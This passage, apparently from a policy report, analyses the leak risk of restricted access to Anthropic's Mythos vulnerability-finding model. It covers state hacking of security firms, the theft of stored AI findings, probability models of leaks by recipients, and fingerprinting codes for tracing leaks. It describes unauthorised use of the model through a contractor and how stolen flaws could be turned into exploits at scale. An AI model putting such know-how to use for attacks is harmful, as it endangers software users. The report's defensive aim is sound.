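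Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio sells decoy systems, argued in Hackread that defenders should plan for intruders who are already inside. In the Mythos case, Anthropic could have set up decoy models at addresses in its usual format. No approved user would have had reason to visit them, so a single visit would have been a strong warning. Decoys work by catching intruders as they explore, so they would miss anyone who already knew the real address.

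A provider can revoke access quickly and on a large scale, as Anthropic did after the June order, but some access stayed open in that case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. The order was not a response to a theft, but it shows that closing one version of a model can leave others open. After a theft, the provider has to cancel the stolen password, every session token and API key issued to the account, and the account's access to any other version of the model.

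None of this recovers what the thief has already copied, and a rival can still train its model months later on answers collected for distillation. When findings are stolen, the provider and the recipient need to work out which flaws the intruder saw and fix those first. Mozilla could do this because it knew which reports the attacker had opened. By 27 August 2015, eight days before it announced the break-in, it had released fixes for every flaw in those reports that could have harmed Firefox users.

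## State hacking of security researchers and security firms

The attacker who read Mozilla's private bug reports needed only one reused password. Intelligence services can put far more work into the same kind of theft. Breaking into a single software company may give them dozens of flaws that somebody has already checked, while finding flaws themselves means searching one program after another. They also learn which of their own secret exploits the defenders have discovered and will soon fix.

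A researcher's computer may hold working exploits and the tools used to build them. It also gives access to the researcher's contacts. People in this field routinely send each other exploit code, so an unusual file from a trusted colleague may not raise suspicion.

Stolen source code is useful for longer, because a thief can keep searching it for flaws after the company has fixed every one it knows about. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Google's security arm Mandiant has watched one suspected Chinese group steal source code from technology companies, look for flaws in it, and use them to break into those companies' customers.

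### North Korea's fake researchers

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group exposed a campaign that it attributed to the North Korean government. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes how the attackers spent months building a reputation. They ran a research blog with analyses of publicly known flaws, including guest posts by real researchers who didn't know whom they were writing for. They also posted videos of their supposed exploits. In one video, shared on 14 January, they claimed to exploit a recently patched flaw in Windows Defender. When viewers pointed out that the video was fake, the attackers used another of their Twitter accounts to insist that it was real.

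After making contact, the hackers asked the researcher to work with them on a software flaw and sent a project for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming software. The project contained the promised exploit source code, but also a malicious file that ran when the researcher built the project, so reading the exploit code first wouldn't have protected them.

Other researchers only followed a link to the blog, and their computers became infected even though they were running up-to-date versions of Windows 10 and Chrome. Google couldn't initially tell how, but later described the campaign as using zero-days. By April 2021, the same attackers had also set up a fake company with a website and social media profiles, according to Dark Reading's *Google Updates on Campaign Targeting Security Researchers* (2021).

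Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a second campaign, probably by the same group. The attackers talked to one researcher for months, first on X and then on an encrypted messaging app, before sending a file that exploited a zero-day in a popular program. The code in the file checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, which researchers often use to open suspicious files, and sent the attackers the information it had collected and a screenshot. The program's maker released a patch on 12 September 2023.

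The group had also written a useful tool, available on GitHub since September 2022, that downloaded debugging symbols from Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and Citrix. These symbols are the names and labels that make compiled programs easier to study. The tool could also download and run any code the attackers chose. Few people would want such a tool unless they looked for software flaws, so anyone who installed it was probably someone the group wanted to hack.

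Google doesn't report what the attackers stole in either campaign. Their effort, including using a zero-day against individual researchers, is strong evidence that they wanted something these people had, but it doesn't establish that they got any unfixed flaws.

North Korea's more recent campaigns have a wider range of targets. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) describes fake job interviews, arranged through GitHub, LinkedIn and private messages, in which candidates have to run malicious code. The interviews target software developers and other technical staff in general, who could easily include someone who maintains an important library or works for a Glasswing recipient. That would give the attackers an opportunity, but the campaign isn't evidence that they are looking for unfixed flaws.

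In 2021, Google advised researchers to use separate physical or virtual machines for research, ordinary browsing, and files from other people, so that a malicious project reaches only the machine that opened it. This takes little effort, but it works only if researchers keep doing it after months of friendly conversation with the person sending the files.

### FireEye's testing tools

On 8 December 2020, the security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its staff used to stage authorized attacks on customers. The tools ranged from short scripts for exploring a network to complete attack frameworks. Many were already public, and none contained a zero-day. FireEye didn't disclose how long the attacker had been inside its network or when the company noticed the breach.

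FireEye published hundreds of detection rules with the announcement. These rules describe the traces that a tool leaves in files, on a computer or in network traffic, so that other companies' security software can recognize it. FireEye also listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so that everyone could patch those first. At that point, it had not seen anyone use the stolen tools.

The Washington Post blamed the theft of FireEye's red team tools on the Russian group APT29. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* (2020) called this unproven. But it noted a few days later that the theft had been connected to SolarWinds, a company whose network-monitoring software attackers had secretly altered.

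The theft of FireEye's tools probably did little damage. A passage quoted in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) compares it with the US National Security Agency's earlier loss of hacking tools, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The NSA had built its tools as weapons, whereas FireEye had mostly modeled its own on malware it had seen in other people's attacks.

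### F5's source code and unfixed flaws

F5 lost more valuable material. The company makes BIG-IP, which distributes traffic among an organization's servers and controls who can reach its applications. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed attacker with long-term access to its network had copied part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix.

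According to people F5 had briefed, the attackers broke into F5 in late 2023 through the company's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against F5's own advice to customers. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the attackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the sources said the wait was meant to outlast the victim's logs, which are expensive and which many companies delete after about a year. The sources blamed Chinese state hackers, and a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

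F5 discovered the breach on 9 August 2025 and, at the US Justice Department's request, waited 67 days to announce it, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). On the day of the announcement, CISA ordered federal agencies to patch or otherwise protect their F5 products by 22 October. In its directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), CISA warned that the attacker could search the source code for new flaws and build exploits tailored to F5's products.

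A week later, F5's security chief reported in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the October updates fixed the high-severity flaws in the stolen files, and that customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times. F5 had seen no attacks using the stolen flaws, and it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let an outsider run code. Two outside firms had found no sign that the intruders had tampered with its software.

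One of the flaws F5 disclosed on 15 October, CVE-2025-53521, is in the part of BIG-IP that controls access to applications. F5 believed at the time that attackers could only use it to disrupt the system. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that F5 learned in March 2026 that an attacker could use it to take over the system without logging in, and that somebody was doing so. F5 raised the severity score to 9.8 out of 10, from the 7.5 reported in New Zealand's NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). The October patch worked, but customers who install the most severe fixes first had too little reason to hurry with it.

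Beazley Security (2026) concluded that attackers appeared to have used the stolen data. That may well be right, but anyone could have found the flaw by comparing the October patch with the previous version. The date of the first attack would help decide between the two explanations, but F5's advisory doesn't give it. An attack before 15 October would suggest that the attackers used the stolen data, because no patch existed to study, whereas one in March would fit both explanations.

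The malware from these attacks doesn't show whether the attackers used the source code either. *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (Markovic, 2026) relays an analysis by the security company Sophos of an implant that hides the attacker's control page in memory, where disk scans can't find it. A related installer lets the infection survive BIG-IP upgrades. Whoever wrote the malware clearly knew BIG-IP well, but they could have learned about it from the source code or by taking apart a device they had bought.

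In September 2026, F5 disclosed another zero-day in the same part of BIG-IP, which attackers were already using to run code without logging in. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) notes that neither F5's vulnerability record nor CISA's catalog entry identifies the attackers. CISA had feared this kind of attack, because patching every flaw on the stolen list does not fix flaws that the thief later finds in the stolen code. But people also find new flaws in such devices without stolen code, so a link to the theft remains a suspicion.

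### Microsoft's bug database

Five former Microsoft employees, whom Reuters interviewed separately, said the company discovered in early 2013 that hackers had broken into its internal database of flaws in its own products, including critical unfixed ones in Windows (Menn, 2017, *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*). They said the database had little protection beyond a password. Microsoft did not disclose the breach publicly and declined to discuss it with Reuters. The employees gave no figure for how long the hackers had access or how many flaws they saw.

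This may not have been state hacking. Experts disagree about whether any government backs the group, which researchers call Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron. The group also broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter that winter through a flaw in Java.

Microsoft's public statement of 22 February 2013 mentioned a small number of infected computers but did not mention the database of flaws. To find out whether anyone had used the stolen flaws, Microsoft staff compared the dates of later attacks with the dates on which each flaw was added to the database and patched. Some of the flaws had been used in attacks, but staff concluded that those attackers could have learned of them elsewhere, which helped Microsoft justify its silence.

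Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to support that conclusion, and their objection is good. Microsoft relied on automatic crash reports to see when attacks began. A well-made exploit usually doesn't crash anything, and government computers with sensitive data are among the least likely to send such reports. The method would therefore have missed many attacks by spies.

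Microsoft probably fixed the stolen flaws within months, according to the former employees. It also separated the database from the rest of its network and required two logins to reach it.

### SentinelOne's account of its defense

Security companies rarely describe attacks on themselves. SentinelOne did so in the spring of 2025, and Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not recall another company that had publicly described the range of threats it faced in such detail.

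SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* reports about 360 false identities and more than 1,000 job applications that the company linked to North Korean IT workers. Some applied to the team that tracks hackers. SentinelOne's recruiters and analysts talked to suspected fake applicants early in the hiring process to learn how they worked, rather than only rejecting them. Recruiters had already noticed odd applicants, and they reported many more once they knew what to look for. SentinelOne then built automatic checks based on what they had learned.

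North Korean IT workers often seek jobs for the salary, so an application to a security company doesn't show that the applicant wanted its secrets. But an applicant who got the job would have a real login and could start taking files whenever the North Korean government asked.

SentinelOne reported in *Follow the Smoke* that suspected Chinese hackers carried out reconnaissance of its systems in October 2024. In early 2025, it also helped stop an intrusion at the company that handled its employees' hardware, where an attacker might have been able to tamper with laptops before employees first used them. The same malware had turned up at more than 70 organizations, so it's unclear whether the attackers knew or cared about the connection to SentinelOne. SentinelOne checked its own hardware, software and network and found no sign that they had got in.

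Criminals tried to get SentinelOne's product too, partly to test their malware against it. One ransomware group copied the websites and email addresses of real businesses and bought licenses through small resellers that checked customers poorly.

### How the response changes what the thief has

| Target | Length of access | What the thief took | Time from discovery to public disclosure | Misuse |
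|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye | Not disclosed | Testing tools without zero-days | Not disclosed | None seen by the announcement |
| F5 | More than a year and a half | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | 67 days | Suspected but not proved |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Descriptions of unfixed flaws | More than four years, through former employees | Disputed |

FireEye's approach of publishing detection rules works well for stolen tools. Once the rules were out, the thief had to rewrite each tool to avoid detection, which removed much of the benefit of stealing it. Publishing a detection rule for an unfixed flaw is riskier because the rule, like a virtual patch, can reveal the flaw to other attackers.

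A patch makes a stolen flaw useless against everyone who installs it. The company has to decide whether to release fixes as they become ready or all at once. Suppose a thief has 20 flaws and the company can fix four a week. If the company releases every fix after five weeks, the thief has 20 usable flaws for five weeks, or 100 flaw-weeks. If it releases four fixes at the end of each week, the total falls to 60. But the thief may infer from a sudden series of security fixes that the company knows about the theft, and may then have a reason to use the remaining flaws quickly.

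An early announcement has the same drawback, but it also helps customers, even if it doesn't include the individual flaws. Customers can look for intruders and take exposed equipment off the internet, as CISA told agencies to do with the pages used to manage F5 devices.

If a company doesn't disclose a theft, the thief can use everything it stole until the fixes arrive. A short silence is defensible while the company prepares patches, and F5 released its patches on the day it announced the theft. But F5 waited 67 days, which is a long time to leave customers unaware that a foreign government may know how to attack them. Microsoft's silence is harder to defend because it continued after the patches were out. Customers who didn't know about the theft had no particular reason to look for intruders who had got in before the patch.

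### Stored AI findings as a target

A thief who copied Anthropic's November backlog of roughly 4,100 confirmed but unreported findings could choose the flaws that suited each target, and the maintainers would not know they had anything to fix.

Experts working by hand could never turn so many flaws into exploits. In Anthropic's Windows test, Mythos Preview cost about $750 per flaw attempted. At that rate, trying all 4,100 would cost about $3 million, which a large intelligence service could easily afford. Flaws in open-source software may be easier or harder to exploit than those in Windows, and the thief would need a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 may already be that capable.

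At least one group of state-aligned hackers already uses AI for a simpler version of this step. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes how Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that attacks governments and defense organizations, used generative AI to turn a public proof of concept for a WordPress plugin into a tool for scanning and attacking many websites.

The simplest protection is to store fewer secret flaws. A developer could do this by slowing its scanning to the rate at which maintainers can handle reports, but it would then find some of the worst flaws later, possibly after an attacker had. A compromise is to keep scanning, report the most dangerous flaws first, and move the details of the rest to encrypted storage with no network connection until a maintainer is ready for them. The everyday system would need only a severity rating and the project's name for each flaw.

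This evidence concerns motive and opportunity. The thefts from FireEye, F5 and Microsoft and the attempts on SentinelOne happened before Project Glasswing began, so they can't show that a state has attacked a recipient of a restricted AI model to get its findings. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview without permission had no known connection to a government.

The lack of a confirmed case so far isn't very reassuring. The intruders at F5 stayed hidden for more than a year and a half, and F5 took another 67 days to announce the breach. If a state had broken into a recipient on the day Glasswing launched, the public would not hear of it until early 2028 on the same timeline.

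## How the number and variety of recipients changes the risk

A thief who wants a tool that 200 organizations hold can target the one with the weakest security. Each new recipient adds another target, along with employees and contractors who might leak the tool. But each also brings in software that defenders might not otherwise search for flaws in time.

### The chance of at least one leak

Let *q* be the chance that a recipient leaks at some point during the window. It then keeps the secret with probability 1 − *q*. If all *N* recipients are equally risky and independent of each other, the chance that every one of them keeps it is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

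```
1 − (1 − q)^N
```

Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, or about 0.5% over 90 days. Nobody has measured the actual rate, so the 2% only illustrates the formula. The chance of at least one leak in that period is then 22% for 50 recipients and 63% for 200.

| Each recipient's assumed chance per year | 50 recipients, 90 days | 200 recipients, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
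| 0.5% | 6% | 22% |
| 2% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 47% | 92% |
| 10% | 73% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. The table also shows that 200 recipients at 0.5% are about as safe as 50 at 2%, so a developer that quadruples its pool has to cut each recipient's risk to a quarter to keep the overall risk the same.

Past cases don't narrow the range much. Microsoft's early-warning program has had one confirmed leak by a partner since 2008. If it averaged 80 partners, that is one leak in about 1,440 partner-years, or about 0.07% per partner per year. But this counts only leaks that somebody noticed and traced, and those partners received details of flaws rather than access to a model that finds them.

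How long recipients have access matters as much as how many there are. Glasswing had about 50 recipients for 56 days, then about 200 for the last seven days before Fable 5 came out, which makes 4,200 recipient-days. If each recipient has a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in that period is 21%, compared with 16% if Anthropic had kept to the first 50. The real difference was probably smaller, since the new recipients had to meet security requirements before they got access.

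### Secrets that every recipient holds

A leak by one recipient may expose only some of the flaws. Suppose each of 200 recipients finds 100 flaws in its own software and tells no other recipient. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking, one recipient will leak on average, and attackers will learn 100 of the 20,000 flaws. With 50 recipients, the expected share is still 0.5%. Adding recipients makes it more likely that someone leaks, but it doesn't change the chance that any particular flaw is exposed.

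This reasoning fails for anything all the recipients hold, such as access to the model or the tools built around it, because a single leak would expose it. It also fails for findings they pool. If all 200 recipients received every finding, and a leak exposed everything a recipient had, each finding would have a 63% chance of leaking instead of 0.5%.

Glasswing's members share some of what they learn. *Zscaler joins Anthropic Project Glasswing on cyber AI* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler planned to share findings with the wider group. These findings could be general lessons or flaws that Zscaler has already fixed, which would do little harm if they leaked. Sharing details of unfixed flaws would be much riskier, and most recipients could do nothing with them.

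### Unequal recipients and their staff

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others. Ten recipients that each have a 20% chance of leaking in a year have a 42% chance of at least one leak in 90 days, slightly more than the 39% for a hundred recipients at 2% each. A developer could therefore reduce the risk more by turning away the ten riskiest applicants than by turning away a hundred typical ones.

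Those ten are hard to identify. A large software company usually has better security than a small nonprofit, but it also has more staff and attracts more capable attackers. Few people would have put F5, which sells security equipment, near the top of a list of risky recipients.

A recipient's location can matter more than its security. If a recipient must report flaws to its government, as companies in China must, a reportable finding is almost certain to reach that government, however carefully the company guards it.

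The risk also depends on how many people at each organization have access, which a count of organizations leaves out. Suppose a recipient has a 2% yearly chance of a leak, all of it from 25 people who are equally likely to leak. At the same risk per person, a recipient with 75 people has a 6% yearly chance, and one with 250 people has an 18% chance, the same as ten recipients with 25 people each.

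David Lindner, who thought thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each new member of the group made a leak more likely. But a shorter list of recipients wouldn't have kept out the Discord users, who apparently got in through a contractor.

### Shared suppliers and the Salesloft Drift breach

The contractor's access was a risk to the whole project, whatever the number of recipients. A supplier that many recipients use creates a similar risk. Let *r* be the chance of a common breach that exposes the secret by itself. The secret survives only if that breach doesn't happen and no recipient leaks separately, so the chance of a leak becomes:

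```
1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)^N
```

If *r* is 5% over the 90 days, the chance of a leak is 26% with 50 recipients and 65% with 200. Cutting the pool to five recipients lowers the chance to 7%, but no cut can lower it below 5%.

A common breach also changes how many recipients leak together. Suppose again that each of 200 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking, but that all the risk comes from one shared supplier. The chance of any leak falls from 63% to 0.5%, but a leak would involve all 200 recipients at once. The average number of leaking recipients is one in both cases. The shared supplier would be better for the model itself, because the first leak does most of the harm. For separate findings, it replaces a likely small loss with an unlikely but much larger one.

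In 2025, one such breach reached about 700 organizations. The software company Salesloft owned Drift, a chatbot for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where many of them kept sales records and support cases. The connection used tokens that let the chatbot read the data without a password. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and copied the customers' tokens.

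*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on 20 August.

More than a dozen security companies were among the victims, and at least four of them later joined Project Glasswing. Anthropic named Palo Alto Networks as a launch partner, and Zscaler (2026) announced its membership two weeks later. Tenable also joined, and Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories.

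The breach came months before Glasswing, so it can't have exposed the project's findings. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift attacks hit Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler* reports that the three companies lost customer and support data but that the attack did not affect their products. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse. But companies connect outside services to their bug trackers and code repositories in much the same way, and a similar breach there could expose unfixed flaws at many recipients in a few days.

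The shared supplier's customers weren't all equally vulnerable. The attackers also had a token for Okta, but Okta's Salesforce settings blocked the connection because it came from an unapproved network address. SpyCloud lost data even though it had already stopped using Drift. A developer could reduce this shared risk by asking recipients which outside services can read their findings, and requiring them to limit those connections and remove old ones.

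### How long a large group can keep a secret

The yearly 2% is an assumption, but one researcher has tried to estimate how often people leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. In the model, each of *N* people has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as the expected number of leaks per year and gets the chance of exposure within *t* years:

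```
L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))
```

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
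| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes prefers the lowest of these rates because it is the most favorable to conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep one for ten years at the same risk. At the FBI's rate, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people.

The formula has a flaw that matters for short windows. A probability can't exceed 1, so the model's expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, even with a million people. Over 90 days, the chance of exposure it gives can't exceed 22%. A correction by Grimes (2016) changed the equations to handle groups whose size varies but kept this limit, as did *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which later applied the model.

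The simpler formula for independent recipients has no such limit and can also be applied to individual people. If 200 recipients each give 25 people access, 5,000 people know the secret. Grimes's lowest rate gives a 0.5% chance of a leak in 90 days, and the highest gives 26%. At the highest rate, a recipient with 25 people has about a 0.6% chance of a leak per year. For the yearly chance to reach the 2% assumed earlier, most of the risk would have to come from something other than insiders, such as stolen accounts and break-ins.

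The estimates of *p* are weak, though. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that three exposed secrets reveal nothing about the secrets that never came out. Leaving those out makes the estimates too high. Grimes also counted everyone at each institution, although most of the staff probably knew nothing, and this pushes the estimates down. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, the estimated rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the generous headcounts outweigh the bias toward exposed cases, but three cases are too few to confirm this.

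Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who noted that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy they exposed. Researchers had even published the results of the Tuskegee study in medical journals. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, so Grimes can fairly count them as insiders. But then the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, which nobody knows.

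Software flaws differ from these secrets in ways that mostly favor attackers. Hagen notes that people may ignore a true confession because they can't tell it from a false one, but an attacker who receives an exploit can run it to see if it works. Grimes also measured how long secrets took to become public, whereas someone who sells a flaw to a spy wants it to stay hidden. Peter Williams sold exploits for three years, and a count of public scandals would not have included him until the end.

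### A company that gains from leaks

The organization that runs the pool can also have reasons to leak. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) modeled a company that buys secret flaws from the people who find them and warns only its paying subscribers, as the security company iDefense did. In the model, one honest researcher and one hacker race to find a single flaw. If the researcher wins, the company protects its subscribers and then decides what to do with the details.

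In the model, the company gains by releasing the details carelessly. Hackers then attack everyone who didn't subscribe, which makes a subscription more valuable, so the company can charge more. Kannan and Telang compared this with a public body that pays researchers nothing and warns everyone for free. Users were almost always worse off with the market, even in many cases where the public body would have received no reports.

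If a rule prevents the company from leaking, the market does better than the public body that doesn't pay researchers, but only when few researchers report flaws voluntarily. In the model, a publicly funded body that pays researchers and warns everyone does best.

At the price that maximizes its profit, the company in the model serves only the third of users with the most to lose. The model's assumptions imply that the other two-thirds would suffer about 30% of the total losses if hackers attacked everyone.

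Kannan and Telang assumed that practical and legal obstacles keep subscribers from reselling or passing on what they learn. The insider cases make that assumption hard to accept for a pool of hundreds of organizations. If subscribers leaked, people outside the pool would suffer most, just as they do when the company leaks.

Glasswing is closer to the public body in one respect, because Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers and the fixes reach everyone. There is no sign that Anthropic has leaked a flaw to increase demand. But it sells security products, and its warnings help that business, so disclosure rules should bind the developer as well as the recipients.

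### The dispute over the 2026 expansion

In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, in addition to the first 50, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House was concerned about both security and computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that talks about adding organizations were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

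The security concern was reasonable. If each recipient had a 2% chance of a leak per year, going from 50 to 120 recipients would have raised the chance of at least one leak within 90 days from 22% to 45%. Five weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed adding. It said the expansion followed close work with the US government, but didn't mention the earlier objection in its announcement.

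Others thought the original pool was too small. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the best security tools used to go to organizations with large budgets, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software had to handle security on their own. Liverton Security's *Project Glasswing and cybersecurity* objects that the consortium concentrates a powerful means of attack in only 52 organizations. It also quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull, who expects adversaries to reach similar capability anyway. If he is right, an organization that waits for access may lose its only chance to use the model before attackers have a similar one.

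Anthropic defended the June expansion by estimating that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Much of the partners' code is private, so outsiders cannot search it on their behalf without their help.

A rough test is whether a recipient prevents more harm than it is expected to add through leaks. If each recipient has a 2% chance of a leak per year, it adds about a 0.5% chance over 90 days. If the average leak did $1 billion of damage, a recipient would have to prevent more than about $5 million of damage by fixing its flaws early. A company whose software runs power grids in several countries could easily do that, but a company that makes a rarely used phone app probably couldn't.

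The risk added by each new recipient also depends on how many there already are. If only the first leak matters, the 51st recipient raises the chance of a leak by 0.39 percentage points and the 201st by 0.18, because someone else may well have leaked already. This is an argument for admitting more recipients once a pool is large, but it depends on the existing risk of a leak already being substantial.

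Keeping the list of new participants private makes it harder for thieves to choose a target, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose well. Companies that advertise their membership, as Zscaler and Tenable did, give up some of that protection for publicity.

### Widening the pool with less risk

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. With 100,000 recipients, each one's yearly chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 100,000 to match the total risk from 50 recipients at 2% each. No vetting process could achieve that, so a pool of that size is safe only if most of its members have little to leak.

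Sending each finding only to the affected maintainer is the easiest way to limit this risk. The maintainer needs the details to write a fix, and other recipients usually don't. At a leak rate of 2% a year per recipient, telling one maintainer adds a 0.5% chance of a leak over 90 days. For a library inside thousands of products, the maintainer may also need to warn a few large suppliers so they can prepare packages, and each one adds to the risk. The wider group can hear about the flaw once a fix is available.

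A developer can also run the scans itself and send the results to organizations that have no access to the model. Anthropic did this with open-source projects such as FreeBSD and FFmpeg. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the flaw found in FFmpeg had survived more than five million automated tests, so a project can gain a lot from the results without being able to leak the model. But the developer then has to collect and check findings about everyone's software, which makes it a more attractive target. For private software, it also needs the customer's source code, which many companies won't hand over.

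Access limited to specific tasks, as in Anthropic's Defense Access tier, falls between scanning on someone's behalf and full access. A recipient that may only check reported flaws in its own products has less to misuse, if the model can reliably detect and refuse other requests.

Admitting recipients in stages shortens the time during which the later ones can leak. Suppose a developer admits 50 recipients at the start of a 90-day window and another 150 halfway through. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak during the window is 46%, compared with 63% if all 200 start together. The developer can also correct weaknesses it finds in the first group before it admits the second. But the later recipients get 45 fewer days to find and fix their flaws, so the order should depend on how long they need as well as on how secure they are. A power company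 that can update its equipment only a few times a year may need to be in the first group.

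## Marking each recipient's copy to trace a leak

With 200 recipients, a developer that discovers a leak may not know which of them to cut off. It could take the model away from everyone, including 199 organizations that did nothing wrong, or suspend nobody and let the leak continue. A canary trap is meant to avoid that choice by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the same material, so the developer can trace a leaked copy to its source. Intelligence agencies used the method long before Tom Clancy named it in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*.

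### From preparation to accusation

The developer starts by finding places in a report where two versions would work equally well. A sentence could say that a program "rejects" or "refuses" a message, and a list could put Windows before or after Linux. Each of these places is a mark. Eight marks allow 2^8 = 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 recipients a different copy.

The developer then records who got which combination. It has to keep this record secret, because anyone who reads it can remove the marks or produce a copy that points to someone else. The developer's own staff need marked copies too, since they can leak.

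When a leaked copy turns up, investigators compare its marks with the record. Eight marks are too few to justify an accusation. About 78% of the possible combinations belong to some recipient, so if the leaker changes one marked word, the copy will probably match the wrong organization's. The leaker may also publish only a few paragraphs, which contain only some of the marks.

The remedy is to use more marks than the labels require. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 199 innocent recipients matches every mark in the leaked text, assuming the developer chooses the versions at random for each recipient.

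| Marks left in the leaked text | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| 8 | 54% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 15 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 30 | About 1 in 5 million |

A leaker who changes two of the 30 marks is still easy to identify, because the chance that any innocent recipient's copy matches the leaked copy on at least 28 marks is below 1 in 10,000.

### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who cooperate can hide their identities much better than a single leaker can. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw describe how colluders compare their copies and change the places where they differ. Suppose the developer labels each copy with eight marks that encode the recipient's number in binary, and the colluders are recipients 77 and 92.

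```
Recipient 77:   0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1
Recipient 92:   0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0
Mixed copy:     0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0   (recipient 76)
```

The copies differ only in the fourth and eighth marks. If the colluders take the fourth mark from the first copy and the eighth from the second, the result is the label of recipient 76, who was not involved. The opposite choice produces the label of recipient 93.

Colluders who compare their copies can't see the marks that are the same in all of them. Fingerprinting codes therefore assume that if all the colluders have the same version of a mark, the forged copy will have it too. This is called the marking assumption, which Amiri explains in a thesis on the subject. The codes assign versions of the marks to recipients so that even a mixed copy resembles the colluders' copies more than anyone else's.

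Boneh and Shaw designed the first fairly practical code of this kind in the 1990s. They also showed that a fixed yes-or-no code can't eliminate errors, according to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010). A designer therefore has to use secret random choices and accept some risk of accusing an innocent recipient. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the number of marks in their code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the colluders requires 16 times as many marks.

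In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) reduced the fourth power to a square and proved that no code can improve on that by more than a constant factor. For each mark, the developer picks at random how common each version will be, then hands out the versions in roughly those proportions. After a leak, the developer scores every recipient. In a common form of scoring, if the leaked copy has a version that one recipient in ten received, those who received it gain 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, so their total stays near zero. The colluders had to take each version from one of their own copies, so their combined score rises.

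The colluders share this gain, so the number of marks needed grows with the square of the number of colluders. With twice as many colluders, each gains about half as much per mark. The random variation in an innocent recipient's total grows only with the square root of the number of marks, so the developer needs four times as many marks to tell a colluder from an innocent recipient.

For *n* recipients, up to *c* colluders and a total chance *e* of accusing anyone innocent, Tardos's original construction needs this many marks, with the logarithm rounded up:

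```
100 × c² × ln(n / e)
```

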